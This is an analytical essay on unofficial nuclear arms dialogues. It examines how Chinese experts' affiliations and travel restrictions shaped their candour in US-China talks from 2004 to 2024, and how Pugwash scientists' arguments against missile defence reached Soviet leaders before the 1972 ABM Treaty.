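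Zhu set up CSGAC, the permanent Chinese counterpart to CISAC, in 1991 and became its first chairman. The defence science commission, where he was a senior official, sponsored the group at first, and a nominally non-governmental association for peace and disarmament did so later. All of CSGAC's members were government employees. At the May meeting, one of the Chinese scientists had told Panofsky that if they accepted government support they would not be speaking as independent scientists, "and you wouldn't want that, would you?" Panofsky answered that he had met the same asymmetry in Moscow and that informal talks were still worth having.

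The American side also had close ties to its government. Before the October trip, the CISAC delegation spent a day preparing in Washington, partly with State Department officials, and in Beijing it met the American ambassador. But CISAC's money came from private foundations. At the May meeting, Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine in front of Chinese weapons designers, none of whom directly questioned any part of China's policy.

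### Who answers to whom

By 2014 Chinese participants in nuclear dialogues came from about a dozen kinds of institution, and Wheeler considered all of them affiliated in some way with national security organisations. Universities, including Tsinghua, Fudan and Peking, had joined by then. They have a different parent body, the Ministry of Education, which directly supervises 75 of them (Prest 2019, *Chinese Ministry of Education delegates more autonomy to 49 universities*).

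| Institution | Parent or sponsor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Academy of Military Science | The People's Liberation Army | Wheeler and Li agree |
| China Academy of Engineering Physics and its institutes | The nuclear weapons programme | Wheeler, Li and Wang agree |
| CSGAC | The defence science commission, later a peace association | Wang; Wheeler confirms the link to the weapons laboratories |
| China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | None officially; senior officials attended its opening | Wheeler, from Chinese state media |
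| China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies | None officially; former officers founded it, and it is reportedly close to the military | Wheeler alone |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | Reportedly the Ministry of State Security | Wheeler alone |
| Leading universities | The Ministry of Education, for the 75 it supervises directly | Prest |

Wheeler probably misidentified one other institute. He describes the China Institute of International Studies as a research institute of military intelligence, though he concedes that some American specialists disagree. It belongs to the Foreign Ministry, and Wheeler seems to have confused it with the military's China Institute for International Strategic Studies. Two entries earlier, he writes that a Shanghai institute "also" reportedly belongs to the Foreign Ministry, although no entry above that one mentions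 the ministry. The ISODARCO list keeps the two institutes apart, with one participant from the China Institute of International Studies and another from a Beijing institute for strategic studies, which was apparently the military institute's older name. A foreign participant who made Wheeler's mistake would take an adviser to diplomats for an intelligence analyst.

A foreigner who knows a participant's parent body knows who can discipline that participant, but less about what the participant thinks. Wheeler believes that the Shanghai institute has somewhat more independence than its counterparts simply because it is not in Beijing. He also notes a general reluctance in China to send the most knowledgeable and best-connected strategists to unofficial meetings. The roomful of bomb designers that Panofsky met in 1988 was therefore unusual. By October of that year, Zhu had replaced most of them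 with a smaller and generally younger group, whom he wanted to train as professional arms control experts.

### Before and after a meeting

Chinese participants had their prepared remarks approved, and they told the Americans that they also held regular coordination sessions before a dialogue. According to Li, experts from the Second Artillery, which operated China's land-based missiles and is now called the Rocket Force, met experts from other organisations before each Track 1.5 meeting. They explained their positions to one another and discussed them frankly. In Li's account, the foreign meeting gave Chinese agencies an occasion to talk to one another that they might not otherwise have had. The sessions could also have been rehearsals of the official line, as they may sound to an outsider, because people who disagree in private can still present a common position at the dialogue.

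Permission to attend did not always include permission to speak. When Track 1.5 talks with the Americans began in the late 1990s, the Second Artillery sent observers, mostly officers who handled its foreign affairs. Later it sent teachers of nuclear strategy from its colleges. It then moved these teachers from the back row to the table and let them join the discussion, while younger scholars took the seats behind them. An American who met a silent officer one year and a talkative one the next might have mistaken the speaker's promotion to the table for a more open Chinese policy.

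University scholars have to collect signatures before they travel. The procedure for staff trips at Peking University's School of International Studies, *国关学院教职工因公出访申报流程* (2019), begins with an online application and a formal invitation letter. The school posts a notice of the trip for five working days. Its administrative head and the head of its Party committee sign the application, and the administration and the committee each stamp it. The papers then go to the university's international office and its central office, and in some cases to the organisation department, which manages Party personnel. Done one after another, these stages take roughly three to six weeks.

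Travel dates are also tightly restricted. For an event from 3 to 5 January, a traveller can leave no earlier than 2 January and must be back by the 6th or 7th, depending on the destination. This prevents holidays at public expense, but leaves little time for an unplanned lunch or an extra day at another institute, where a visitor might talk more freely than in the conference room.

Hosting foreigners is harder still. Under the same school's conference rules, *国关学院关于举办涉外会议的申报、审批流程* (2019), organisers must announce an international meeting in September of the previous year. Six months before it opens, they submit the agenda, guest list and short biographies, and they may start preparations only once the Ministry of Education has approved. They should not normally invite serving foreign officials, military personnel or diplomats, or former political leaders, and a university that wants to do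 so must apply separately. These rules make Track 1.5 meetings awkward for universities to organise, which gives an advantage to bodies like the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which co-hosted the Beijing nuclear talks and specialises in mediating between Chinese officials and Western visitors.

The school's conference organisers must file a summary within two months of the meeting. An article on the Chinese website Aisixiang acknowledges that some scholars also report their impressions to the government after visiting the United States. The article responded to news in 2019 that the American authorities had cancelled or reviewed the visas of about thirty Chinese scholars and policy experts. It defends the practice on the grounds that some American experts do the same, and that first-hand accounts make both governments less likely to misjudge each other. The American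 organisers of the nuclear talks did brief their own government, so reporting home is poor evidence that a participant is merely an agent. It matters more whether the participant may refuse to report or may publish a dissenting account, and the two sides differ on this.

### Professional habit and state purpose

Li directed the arms control division of a weapons institute before he became a professor at Tsinghua. He thinks scientific habits drew his former colleagues into the dialogues. At first they chose technical topics, such as verification and the consequences of nuclear war, which they could discuss with graphs and formulas as at a physics conference. They made friends, gained confidence and moved on to policy. Their institutes sent younger scientists to train at Princeton, Stanford and other American universities, and by 2011 most of these trainees had important roles in the dialogues.

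Li argues that expertise and professional culture explain why scientists from the weapons institutes joined the dialogues readily while missile officers from the Second Artillery were reluctant. Both groups held sensitive secrets and foreigners pressed both to talk, so Li reasons that neither secrecy nor pressure can explain the difference.

The weak point is the claim that their secrets were equally sensitive. Wheeler's American informants said that Chinese participants avoided anything operational. A warhead physicist can discuss test limits or verification at length without touching on operations, but a missile officer's job is mostly operations. Li also doesn't mention the Central Military Commission's approval in 1988. Wheeler quotes Li's account to show how Chinese experts typically portray their participation as "objective, sincere, and benign".

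Other evidence points to institutional self-interest. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, overruled the heads of the weapons programme and ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Zhu and his colleagues learned from this that international politics could suddenly change their work, and they expected the Americans to push for a complete test ban. Talking to Panofsky was a way to find out what to expect. Wang thinks they may also have wanted arms control for its own sake, and cites a 1992 paper in which Zhu warned that new weapons usually start new arms races.

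The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association had a more openly political purpose. When it opened in 2001, state media called it the country's first non-governmental organisation for disarmament. Vice Premier Qian Qichen said that it would convey China's "principled stance and policy" to the outside world and promote the country's image. By that description, its staff are sanctioned spokespeople. But the association also invites scholars and officers from other institutions to meet foreigners, and their beliefs cannot be inferred from its founding purpose. Li cites Yang Chengjun, a participant from the Second Artillery, who returned from one dialogue and published a 2007 article urging China to be more open about its nuclear strategy. The article appeared in the state-run *China Daily*, so someone in authority presumably found its argument acceptable.

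Li and Qian explain different things. Professional habits help to explain why the physicists wanted to go and why they could talk to the Americans they met. The state's purposes explain why it let them go. Both explanations could apply to the same expert. Zhu, for example, wanted arms control studies to flourish in China and also told his delegation each night what to say.

### Tighter rules under Xi Jinping

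The rules for foreign contact have mostly become stricter since Xi took over the Party leadership in 2012, but some have been relaxed. British Council's *China relaxes controls academic and research staff travelling overseas* describes central guidance that let universities and research institutes set their own plans for academic travel without prior government approval. In practice, Prest reports, only 26 of the 75 universities under the Ministry of Education could approve staff trips themselves until December 2019, when the ministry gave the other 49 the same right. At Peking University, approval still required a Party official's signature.

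LeidenAsiaCentre's *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022) warns against interpreting stricter rules as a decision to discourage academic ties. Many of them were side effects of domestic politics, above all the anti-corruption campaign, which made officials suspicious of foreign trips in general. Political and security concerns affected scholars separately, through "foreign affairs discipline" and rules on information security. Many Chinese scholars in the social sciences and humanities complained about the resulting restrictions. A scholar who cancels on a foreign host may have run out of permitted travel days rather than fallen under suspicion.

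Jia Qingguo, a professor of international relations at Peking University, criticised the restrictions in 2021 in a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main advisory body, of which he was a member. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could harm policy’*, he wrote that some institutes required two people's approval for a meeting with a foreigner and a detailed report afterwards. They also barred their experts from meeting the same foreigner more than twice a year.

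That last rule is especially damaging to dialogues, because Wheeler's main conclusion was that unofficial talks become useful only over years of continuous contact. Many of the same Americans attended both the Beijing and the Hawaii nuclear talks. In a year when both took place, a Chinese participant under this rule could have reached the limit just by attending them, and so been unable to meet those Americans for a visit or a private dinner in between. Jia attributed the rule only to some institutes, and it is unclear whether a large conference would have counted as a meeting with each person present.

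Jia accepted that some limits were necessary but objected that excessive ones deprived the government of good advice. He put the case in language the leadership could hardly dispute. His essay on the subject, *Have good academic exchanges and tell good Chinese stories* (2021), opens with Xi's remark that openness brings progress and seclusion leads to backwardness. He later proposed relaxing control over non-governmental efforts to tell China's story abroad, as the newsletter Pekingnology reported in *Jia Qingguo calls on Beijing to relax control*. Insider experts like Jia argue for more freedom by presenting it as a service to the state, and he could evidently do so in public without losing his place on the advisory body.

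In September 2024, the forecast *China's people-to-people exchanges will diminish* noted that Beijing had made it easier for foreigners to enter the country, but that its security services were warning of foreign espionage and it was still tightening its data security laws. The forecast expected the restrictions on Chinese contact with foreigners to stay, and bureaucracy to keep limiting foreigners' access to local experts. The dialogues have continued, but a narrower group may now attend them, because a scholar with a patron in a ministry can collect the necessary signatures more easily.

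## What Chinese experts said in the nuclear talks of 2004 to 2019

Between 2004 and 2019, American and Chinese experts met 22 times to discuss nuclear weapons, half the time in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The two governments rarely held official talks on the subject, so Americans had almost nowhere else to question Chinese specialists about nuclear strategy. Many of the same people returned year after year, and participants from both countries later described what they had heard. Of all such series of meetings, this one is the best test of how candid Chinese experts could be.

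Nearly all the evidence comes from people who ran or took part in the talks. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) collects essays by two American and two Chinese participants. Brad Roberts attended most of the meetings, briefly helped to organise them, and worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013. Santoro and Gromoll were also involved. Santoro co-organised the talks, and Gromoll, a former State Department official, attended many rounds. American organisers also wrote the reports on individual meetings, and they rarely named the speakers. Most of the surviving Chinese statements are therefore paraphrases by Americans who had a reason to show that the talks were worthwhile. But they also report failures quite freely, and General Yao Yunzhu confirms the general course of events in her essay for *Taking Stock*.

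The first Beijing meeting, in April 2004, had 29 participants, who presented formal papers and answered questions. From 2009 the Beijing talks were meant to be annual, and attendance nearly tripled as generals, weapons scientists and diplomats joined. The Hawaii meetings had a larger share of academics and spent more time on concepts and role-playing exercises. Both series were off the record, and the organisers began each meeting by reminding participants that they were speaking in a private capacity. *A Realistic Way Forward for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2018) describes the Beijing round of August 2017, which had eight sessions over two days, most with one speaker from each country followed by a discussion.

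### From talking points to open disagreement, and back

In the early rounds, the Chinese participants brought stilted talking points, especially on Taiwan. Santoro (2022) adds in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the discussions were unfocused and tended to follow the news. Roberts remembers that participants, not only the Chinese, often recited well-known national positions.

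Part of the trouble was that the two sides understood key terms differently. The Chinese participants associated "deterrence" with blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. The Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons in a crisis or to start an arms race. The Chinese applied the phrase to the whole relationship between the two countries, and wondered whether Washington wanted to freeze that relationship and halt China's rise. The two sides took four or five years to agree on basic terms. During that time, the Americans probably mistook some misunderstandings for evasion.

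Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the participants needed three to five years to trust each other enough for real discussion. From the late 2000s, members of the Chinese delegation regularly disagreed with each other in front of the Americans. They argued about whether China had to be able to "rain thousands" of warheads on the United States to deter it, or needed only enough warheads to leave it unsure whether one might get through. Some asked whether China's pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons applied to Taiwan, since Beijing regards the island as part of China.

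A delegation can stage such arguments, and Wheeler was wary of reading much into them. A discussion of satellites is better evidence of candour. Some Chinese participants reasoned that American forces depend so heavily on satellites that destroying the satellites early in a conflict would make the United States back down. The Americans replied that such an attack would be highly escalatory and, in some circumstances, could even justify a nuclear response. The Chinese seemed incredulous. It is hard to see why a government would script this mistake, which revealed a dangerous gap in Chinese thinking to the Americans and gave them the chance to correct it.

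Chinese participants also said things outside the formal sessions that they avoided saying in them. In an exercise about the collapse of North Korea, the players representing China's leaders avoided a decision by asking what the United States would recommend. They later explained that they had to be careful because China would face problems if North Korea learned that they were discussing its collapse with Americans. In private, Chinese participants complained more than once that China did not want another nuclear enemy on its border.

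Official positions became prominent again in the 2010s. Yao dates the decline to 2017 and blames the Trump administration, while Roberts thinks the limits of the talks were already visible in 2009. For example, some Chinese participants had once reluctantly conceded that extended deterrence, the American promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, kept Japan from building its own bomb. By February 2015 a few were saying that it "molests" Chinese interests, according to *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015). Roberts heard talking points on missile defence that echoed President Putin's, and arguments on arms control that had not changed since the 1990s.

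Chinese participants did not return completely to the official line. Santoro and Gromoll describe a new sense of urgency about arms control at the 2016 round, where Chinese participants disclosed that the military had orders to work out how far the American and Russian arsenals would have to shrink before China could join negotiations. Tighter political control is only one possible reason for the repetition. After a decade, each side knew the other's main arguments, and newcomers had to hear them again. From 2018, the Chinese participants were also much more junior and probably had less freedom to improvise. But at a smaller Track 2 meeting that replaced the Beijing round in autumn 2019, Chinese academics and analysts made what Santoro and Gromoll call "concerted and coordinated" comments about American military activity near China's coast.

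Roberts writes that the Chinese experts, like their American counterparts, sometimes struggled to decide how much to explain the official line and how much to give their own opinions. So insider experts like these can say different things from one session to the next without having changed their minds.

### The no-first-use debate of 2008

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. This policy of no first use requires a force that can survive an attack and still retaliate. By the 2000s, American weapons were making that harder. Accurate conventional missiles might destroy much of China's small arsenal, and on a strict reading the promise would forbid a nuclear response. If the United States then used nuclear weapons, its missile defences might stop the few remaining Chinese missiles.

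In 2008 the American participants learned that China had conducted a high-level review of its no-first-use policy. Roberts recalls that the debate over whether to keep the promise, abandon it or attach conditions to it "erupted in front of us". The Chinese participants said that Party leaders had decided to deal with any weakness first by improving the quality of China's weapons, because a large increase in their number would contradict the country's "peaceful rise". In Santoro and Gromoll's less detailed account, the Chinese delegation reported a wide-ranging debate and said that no first use had prevailed, but did not elaborate.

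The episode is mixed evidence of independence. The participants went beyond the official line by admitting that Beijing had considered dropping a policy it presents as permanent, and a cautious spokesperson would not have done so without permission. But they also reported that Beijing had kept the policy, which agreed with the official line. The disclosure was also useful to the state, because it reassured the Americans that the promise still held and warned them that their new weapons were straining it. Officials could have approved such a message, but the published accounts do not record whether they did. Some participants went further and said that China could not keep to no first use if a conventional attack was wearing down its nuclear force. This was harder to reconcile with the official line, which allows no exceptions.

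The episode is better evidence of the experts' access than of their influence. They knew that a review had taken place and how the leaders had justified the result, which an ordinary academic would not have known. Neither American account states which of them had advised the leaders or whether the advice had mattered.

It is also unclear how much the Americans learned from it. Yao believes that after several rounds they stopped questioning whether the policy was genuine but still doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances. According to Santoro and Gromoll, the Americans told the Chinese they gave the promise little weight, because nobody could verify it and it did not necessarily determine how China would deploy or use its weapons.

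### The advice that the Party rejected

The American government wanted the unofficial talks to lead to official ones. In 2006 Presidents Bush and Hu agreed to start an official nuclear dialogue, but it produced only one experts' seminar, at the Pentagon in April 2008. China cancelled the follow-up because of an American arms sale to Taiwan. The Obama administration then invited China to regular high-level talks on strategic stability, and by 2013 had been waiting two years for an answer.

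In June 2013 Obama and Xi Jinping held a friendly summit at Sunnylands in California. Many Chinese participants in the unofficial talks told the Americans afterwards that they would recommend accepting the invitation to official talks. The organisers were ready to draft an agenda, but Beijing still did not agree. Chinese participants said that conditions were not "ripe", but not what would make them so. They expected the Americans to press for details of China's forces, and feared that official talks would make nuclear weapons the centre of the relationship, as they had been between Washington and Moscow. Later they added that the unofficial talks were going so well that official ones were unnecessary.

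Some of the same experts disagreed with this position. By the middle of the decade several openly favoured official talks, and one complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". Roberts concluded that the Party had rejected the "apparently unanimous" advice of its experts.

The report on the February 2015 round, however, describes Chinese participants insisting that conditions were not ripe, while some said they too wanted stronger official contacts. Senior participants doubted that officials could examine the issues in as much depth. If Roberts is right, several people must have defended a decision at the talks that they had advised against at home, as an insider expert might well do. Alternatively, the experts may have agreed only later, or less completely than they led the Americans to believe.

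The experts' complaint that they were not heard was probably sincere. "We are on your side, but our superiors refuse" is a familiar negotiating tactic because it keeps the other side friendly and usually risks little. But foreigners valued these experts largely for their access to leaders, so admitting that they were ignored made them less valuable. The experts disagreed with the government's decision, and they could tell foreigners so and still take part in the talks.

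The Chinese experts were much more independent than influential on whether China should negotiate with the United States. But in 2015 they said that the meetings helped them answer questions from the most senior levels about American policy. The leadership apparently wanted to know what the Americans thought, but did not want advice on whether to negotiate with them.

The experts also had different reasons for wanting official talks. Roberts thought that some hoped to understand and reduce nuclear risks, while others wanted another platform for condemning American weapons. This weakens Santoro and Gromoll's claim that the talks built an epistemic community, because the experts may have agreed in recommending official talks without sharing the beliefs behind that recommendation.

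In September 2020 a senior participant told Roberts's workshop that the authorities had asked Beijing's think tanks to suggest topics for dialogue. The two governments held official talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but these soon stalled. None of the accounts shows that the experts' advice led to the talks.

### What the Americans heard about the size of China's arsenal

Throughout the talks, Chinese participants played down the future growth of China's arsenal. They described the general direction of policy but refused to give numbers, arguing that a weaker power protects itself by keeping its opponent uncertain. One compared American questions to a guest's request to look in the bedroom and the closets.

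| Date | What Chinese participants said | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | China would improve quality first, because a large increase would contradict its "peaceful rise" | Roberts |
| Early 2010s | China would not seek parity, meaning an arsenal equal to America's, but might need a larger and more varied force | Santoro and Gromoll |
| February 2015 | China's policy was not to seek parity with the United States or Russia | Cossa and colleagues |
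| August 2017 | China would not "sprint to parity", and still wanted a "lean and effective" force | Cossa and colleagues |
| Autumn 2019 (Track 2) | American military activity could lead China to adjust its numbers | Santoro and Gromoll |

In June 2021 the Washington Post reported that China was building more than 100 missile silos in its western desert. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, writes that China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put it at 620 in June 2026 (Choi 2026, *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). The growth may not have been steady, as the Pentagon's report of December 2025 found that production had slowed in 2024. Schneider (2026) quotes and criticises that report in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear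 Weapons Capabilities*.

While the talks lasted, China did more or less what its experts said it was doing, and a rough calculation shows that its stockpile grew much faster afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists estimated the stockpile at about 200 warheads, apparently in 2006. If 620 is more than double the figure for 2019, China had fewer than 310 warheads that year. It would then have added fewer than nine a year between 2006 and 2019, and more than 44 a year since. The exact rates are unreliable because the estimates come from different organisations, but the difference between them is large.

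Some of their assurances have also held up better than others. The denial that China sought parity has not yet proved false, since the United States keeps about 1,770 warheads deployed, nearly three times China's whole estimated stockpile. The stated preference for quality over quantity is much harder to defend now that the arsenal has doubled. It is almost impossible to check whether the force is "lean and effective", because nobody ever attached a number to the phrase. If the minimum is whatever it takes to survive an American attack and get past American defences, China can keep building and still say it has only the minimum.

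### Deception, ignorance or a change of policy

The case for deception is strongest for the last years of the talks. In 2016 and 2017 Xi publicly promised "a great rise in strategic capabilities" and breakthroughs in deterrence. China must also have planned the silos well before satellites photographed them. Yet in August 2017 the Chinese participants insisted that the ongoing military reforms would not transform nuclear policy. The agenda lists Sun Xiangli, of the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons, as the Chinese speaker in the opening session, where the denial of a sprint to parity first came up. An expert at that academy could have known of plans for more warheads.

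However, the Chinese participants said openly that they were concealing numbers, and they warned several times that the arsenal might grow. They said China might need more weapons for minimum deterrence if American missile defences improved, and that China, unlike the Soviet Union, could afford an arms race. A delegation sent to lull the Americans would probably not have given these warnings so often. But the warnings also served Chinese policy by giving Washington a reason to limit its defences.

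The participants may not have known. According to Semafor, the nuclear expert Tong Zhao believes that many top Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy. Roberts also noticed that some technical expertise in China seemed isolated in very small groups. The 2017 agenda lists Ouyang Wei, a senior colonel at the National Defence University, as the Chinese speaker on military reform. The published list names 19 Chinese participants, none of them missile officers from the Rocket Force, but it may be incomplete, since about 80 people attended. Sun, who directed research on arms control, would not necessarily have known how many warheads the leaders intended to order either.

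The participants in 2008 had known a good deal about the leaders' reasoning, but the experts may have lost that access later. The reforms of the following decade concentrated power in the Central Military Commission, and by 2018 the leaders were ignoring the experts' advice on official talks. The experts may also have learned of a new plan late, if at all.

A third possibility is that the assurances were true when the experts gave them, and the policy changed later. Zhang argues that the size of China's force has depended on which country its leaders saw as the main adversary. China built its force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union, and the present expansion applies the same strategy to a new adversary. Tong Zhao attributes the build-up largely to a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was encouraging American assertiveness. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control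 and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) reports that Chinese participants at Track 2 talks in July 2025 still spoke of minimum deterrence, but said that the existing arsenal was now thought insufficient even for that.

The best explanation for the 2008 assurance is that the policy changed later, because the arsenal grew slowly for about another decade. That explanation fits the statements of August 2017 less well, because the new policy may already have existed. The academics who spoke then seem most likely not to have known of any change. Some of the officers and weapons scientists may have known more and kept quiet, but the published evidence does not show which ones. For most of the period, Americans who took the assurances as a description of existing policy were not badly misled. Any who took them as a forecast were mistaken, because no one in the room had the power to guarantee future policy.

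### Shanghai, March 2024

The Beijing and Hawaii talks ended after the 2019 round, and detailed unofficial discussion of nuclear weapons did not resume until March 2024. Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a reprinted Reuters report, describes two days of Track 2 talks in a Shanghai hotel. The American delegation had about half a dozen members, including former officials. The Chinese delegation consisted of scholars and analysts, several of them former military officers. This account, too, comes from participants. Santoro, who organised the American side, described the talks to Reuters, and his fellow delegate Lyle Morris confirmed the description. The Chinese delegates did not respond to requests for comment.

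The Americans asked whether China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it faced defeat in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese said it would not, and that they were "absolutely convinced" China could win such a war by conventional means. They added that China still followed a no-first-use policy and had no interest in parity, let alone superiority. Santoro summed up their position as "nothing has changed, business as usual".

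The assurance about Taiwan is weaker than it sounds. The Americans had asked about a war that China was losing, but the Chinese justified their assurance by saying that China would win. Someone could sincerely believe that without knowing what the leaders would do if it proved wrong. The Pentagon had concluded the previous October that China would consider nuclear use if a conventional defeat over Taiwan threatened the Party's rule. Chinese participants had themselves asked in the earlier talks whether no first use covered Taiwan.

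The delegates' claim that nothing had changed was also odd, nearly three years after the discovery of the silos. They probably meant that the principles were the same, since they defended the modernisation as a response to better American missile defences, better surveillance and stronger alliances. One cited studies which found that Chinese weapons were still vulnerable to an American strike. None of the delegates would discuss the details of the build-up.

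The State Department, which had not taken part, told Reuters that such talks could be "beneficial" but could not replace official negotiations. It said those required participants who could "speak authoritatively" about matters that were often highly compartmentalised within the Chinese government. This objection is valid when an assurance depends on secret war plans or on a decision that leaders have yet to make, because retired officers and scholars can explain the official line accurately without knowing the plans or what leaders will decide. The objection applies less to their reasoning, such as the argument about vulnerability, which American analysts could examine for themselves.

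Official talks had not filled the gap. In May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, a senior American arms control official, told Congress that China had still not responded to proposals the United States had made for reducing nuclear risks at their official meeting in November 2023.

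## How foreign arguments reached Soviet leaders

The Chinese experts in the nuclear talks apparently could not persuade their leaders to open official negotiations. Soviet scientists are more likely to have changed their government's policy. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a ballistic missile defence around Moscow, and its spokesmen presented such systems as harmless. Over the next several years, American scientists repeatedly told Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous, and some of those colleagues could reach the Soviet leadership. In May 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which both superpowers gave up defending their whole territory against missiles.

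### How a missile defence can increase the danger

The American argument against missile defense is counterintuitive, because an interceptor only destroys a weapon that is about to kill people. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani divides the argument into a claim about arms races and a claim about crises.

A missile defence can feed an arms race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose country A thinks that 100 warheads landing on country B are enough to deter B from attacking. If B has no defence, A needs 100 warheads. B then builds 200 interceptors, each with a one-in-two chance of stopping a warhead. If A knew this, it would increase its force to 200 warheads, of which about 100 would get through. But A does not know how well the interceptors work, so its cautious planners assume that all of them will hit, and A increases its force to 300. In a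 war the interceptors would stop about 100 of these and about 200 would land, twice as many as if B had built no defence.

More generally, if A wants *D* warheads to land and assumes each of B's *I* interceptors has a success rate of *p*, it builds *D* + *pI* warheads. B ends up worse off whenever *p* is higher than the true rate. A may also respond quite cheaply by putting three warheads on each of 100 missiles instead of building 200 more missiles.

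Missile defences can also make it tempting to strike first. Suppose countries A and B each have 300 warheads and 200 interceptors, and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. If B attacks with everything, about 200 warheads land on A. If A strikes first and destroys 80 per cent of B's warheads, B has only 60 left to fire back. A can aim three interceptors at each, so about eight get through. Both governments would know this, and in a crisis each would fear that the other was about to strike.

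American war planning was largely consistent with this argument. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), the US Strategic Air Command assigned 100 Minuteman missiles to attack Soviet anti-missile sites. In March 1968, while this planning was under way, the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how decoys, jamming and radar blackouts could defeat a missile defence at no great cost. The planners evidently did not trust these methods enough to assign the 100 missiles to other targets, so the Soviet defence led the US to aim extra warheads at Soviet territory even though many physicists expected it to fail.

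The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case that scientists brought this argument to the Soviet leadership, and Rani's study tests it. His case has four steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American scientists concluded that missile defences were destabilising | Their papers and articles from the time |
| They persuaded leading Soviet scientists | The recollections of two Americans; a letter from Soviet scientists in 1983 |
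| Those scientists took the argument to Soviet leaders | Good evidence of their access; very little of what they said |
| The leaders accepted limits because of it | Inference from the timing and from the government's language |

### Udaipur and Glassboro

Jack Ruina, who had recently directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Millionshchikov, who took over the Soviet Pugwash group that year, was deeply sceptical. He met American scientists several more times and was more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two Americans who saw him before and after thought the extra meetings had changed his mind, though other accounts of his views differ.

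Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and leading participant in the later exchanges, names a second Soviet scientist who was persuaded. In *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989), he writes that the Americans proposed a treaty in 1964, and that Millionshchikov and Artsimovich then helped persuade their government to accept the idea. Artsimovich was used to this style of reasoning, as his answer to Brennan about weapon locks had shown.

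The argument that missile defences reward the side that strikes first was foreign to the way many other Soviet delegates thought about war. The Soviet military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so the argument would not have troubled a general with such a plan.

The official Soviet position also favored missile defense. In October 1964 General Talensky, the Pugwash regular who had lunched with Brennan, defended anti-missile systems in the Moscow journal *International Affairs*. He argued that they were purely defensive and let a country rely on its own strength rather than its enemy's restraint. Talensky had probably heard the American argument against them by then and rejected it.

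In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the case for limits directly to the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara later recalled Kosygin answering angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. More than three years after Udaipur, the converted scientists had either not yet reached Kosygin with the argument or failed to persuade him.

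The Soviet side was no longer united, however. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences and a military official in the same delegation argued against it. Rani takes this episode from Evangelista, who found that the disagreement drew political leaders' attention. It seems unlikely that the disagreement was scripted for foreigners, because the premier had just publicly taken one of the two sides.

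### Three days in Moscow

By then Pugwash had produced a smaller forum, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, which Doty led for the Americans and Millionshchikov for the Soviets. It met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. The American record of the meeting, *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, is the best surviving evidence of how Soviet scientists and officials received the argument.

The Soviet side supplied the agenda, which included "ways of reducing" anti-missile systems and "keeping them thin", six months after Kosygin had defended such systems at Glassboro. Foreign arguments may have persuaded the Soviet participants, but they may also simply have wanted to stop the missile defence that the American government had announced in September.

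Doty began by regretting that the two sides had not kept in close contact for the past three years. If repeated conversations had changed Soviet minds, then, most of them must have taken place in 1964 or in other settings. He said that the Americans had once thought no effective defence was conceivable, because the attacker could always add missiles cheaply, but that this argument had proved inconclusive. Both governments now seemed determined to have some defences, which he thought tolerable if they stayed thin.

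Ruina described an arms race of action and reaction that could only move forwards. He explained that the Americans were developing missiles with several warheads largely to get through Soviet defences, but that such missiles could also look like preparations for a first strike. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, thought that 100 to 200 missiles a side would once have been enough for deterrence. He said that a missile defence would be extremely unsettling with forces that small, and safe only if both sides had given up their missiles altogether.

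Aleksandr Shchukin may have been the most important listener. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies him as a lieutenant general and deputy head of the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet weapons production. At the conference, Shchukin asked whether the Americans meant that missile defence had caused them to develop multiple warheads, and said that if so, he disagreed. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, replied that it was actually happening. Shchukin had disputed the central claim of the American argument at a meeting often counted among that argument's successes. Two years later he joined the Soviet delegation to the official arms talks.

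The Soviet participants argued in turn that any agreement had to cover offensive missiles and defences together. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry, was pleased to hear the Americans discuss the two at once, and said it was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. Wiesner admitted that the Soviets had been saying this for some time, and agreed with them. Millionshchikov called the American change a definite advance. The scientists on each side had therefore adopted part of the other's case before the diplomats met. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty together with an interim agreement on offensive missiles.

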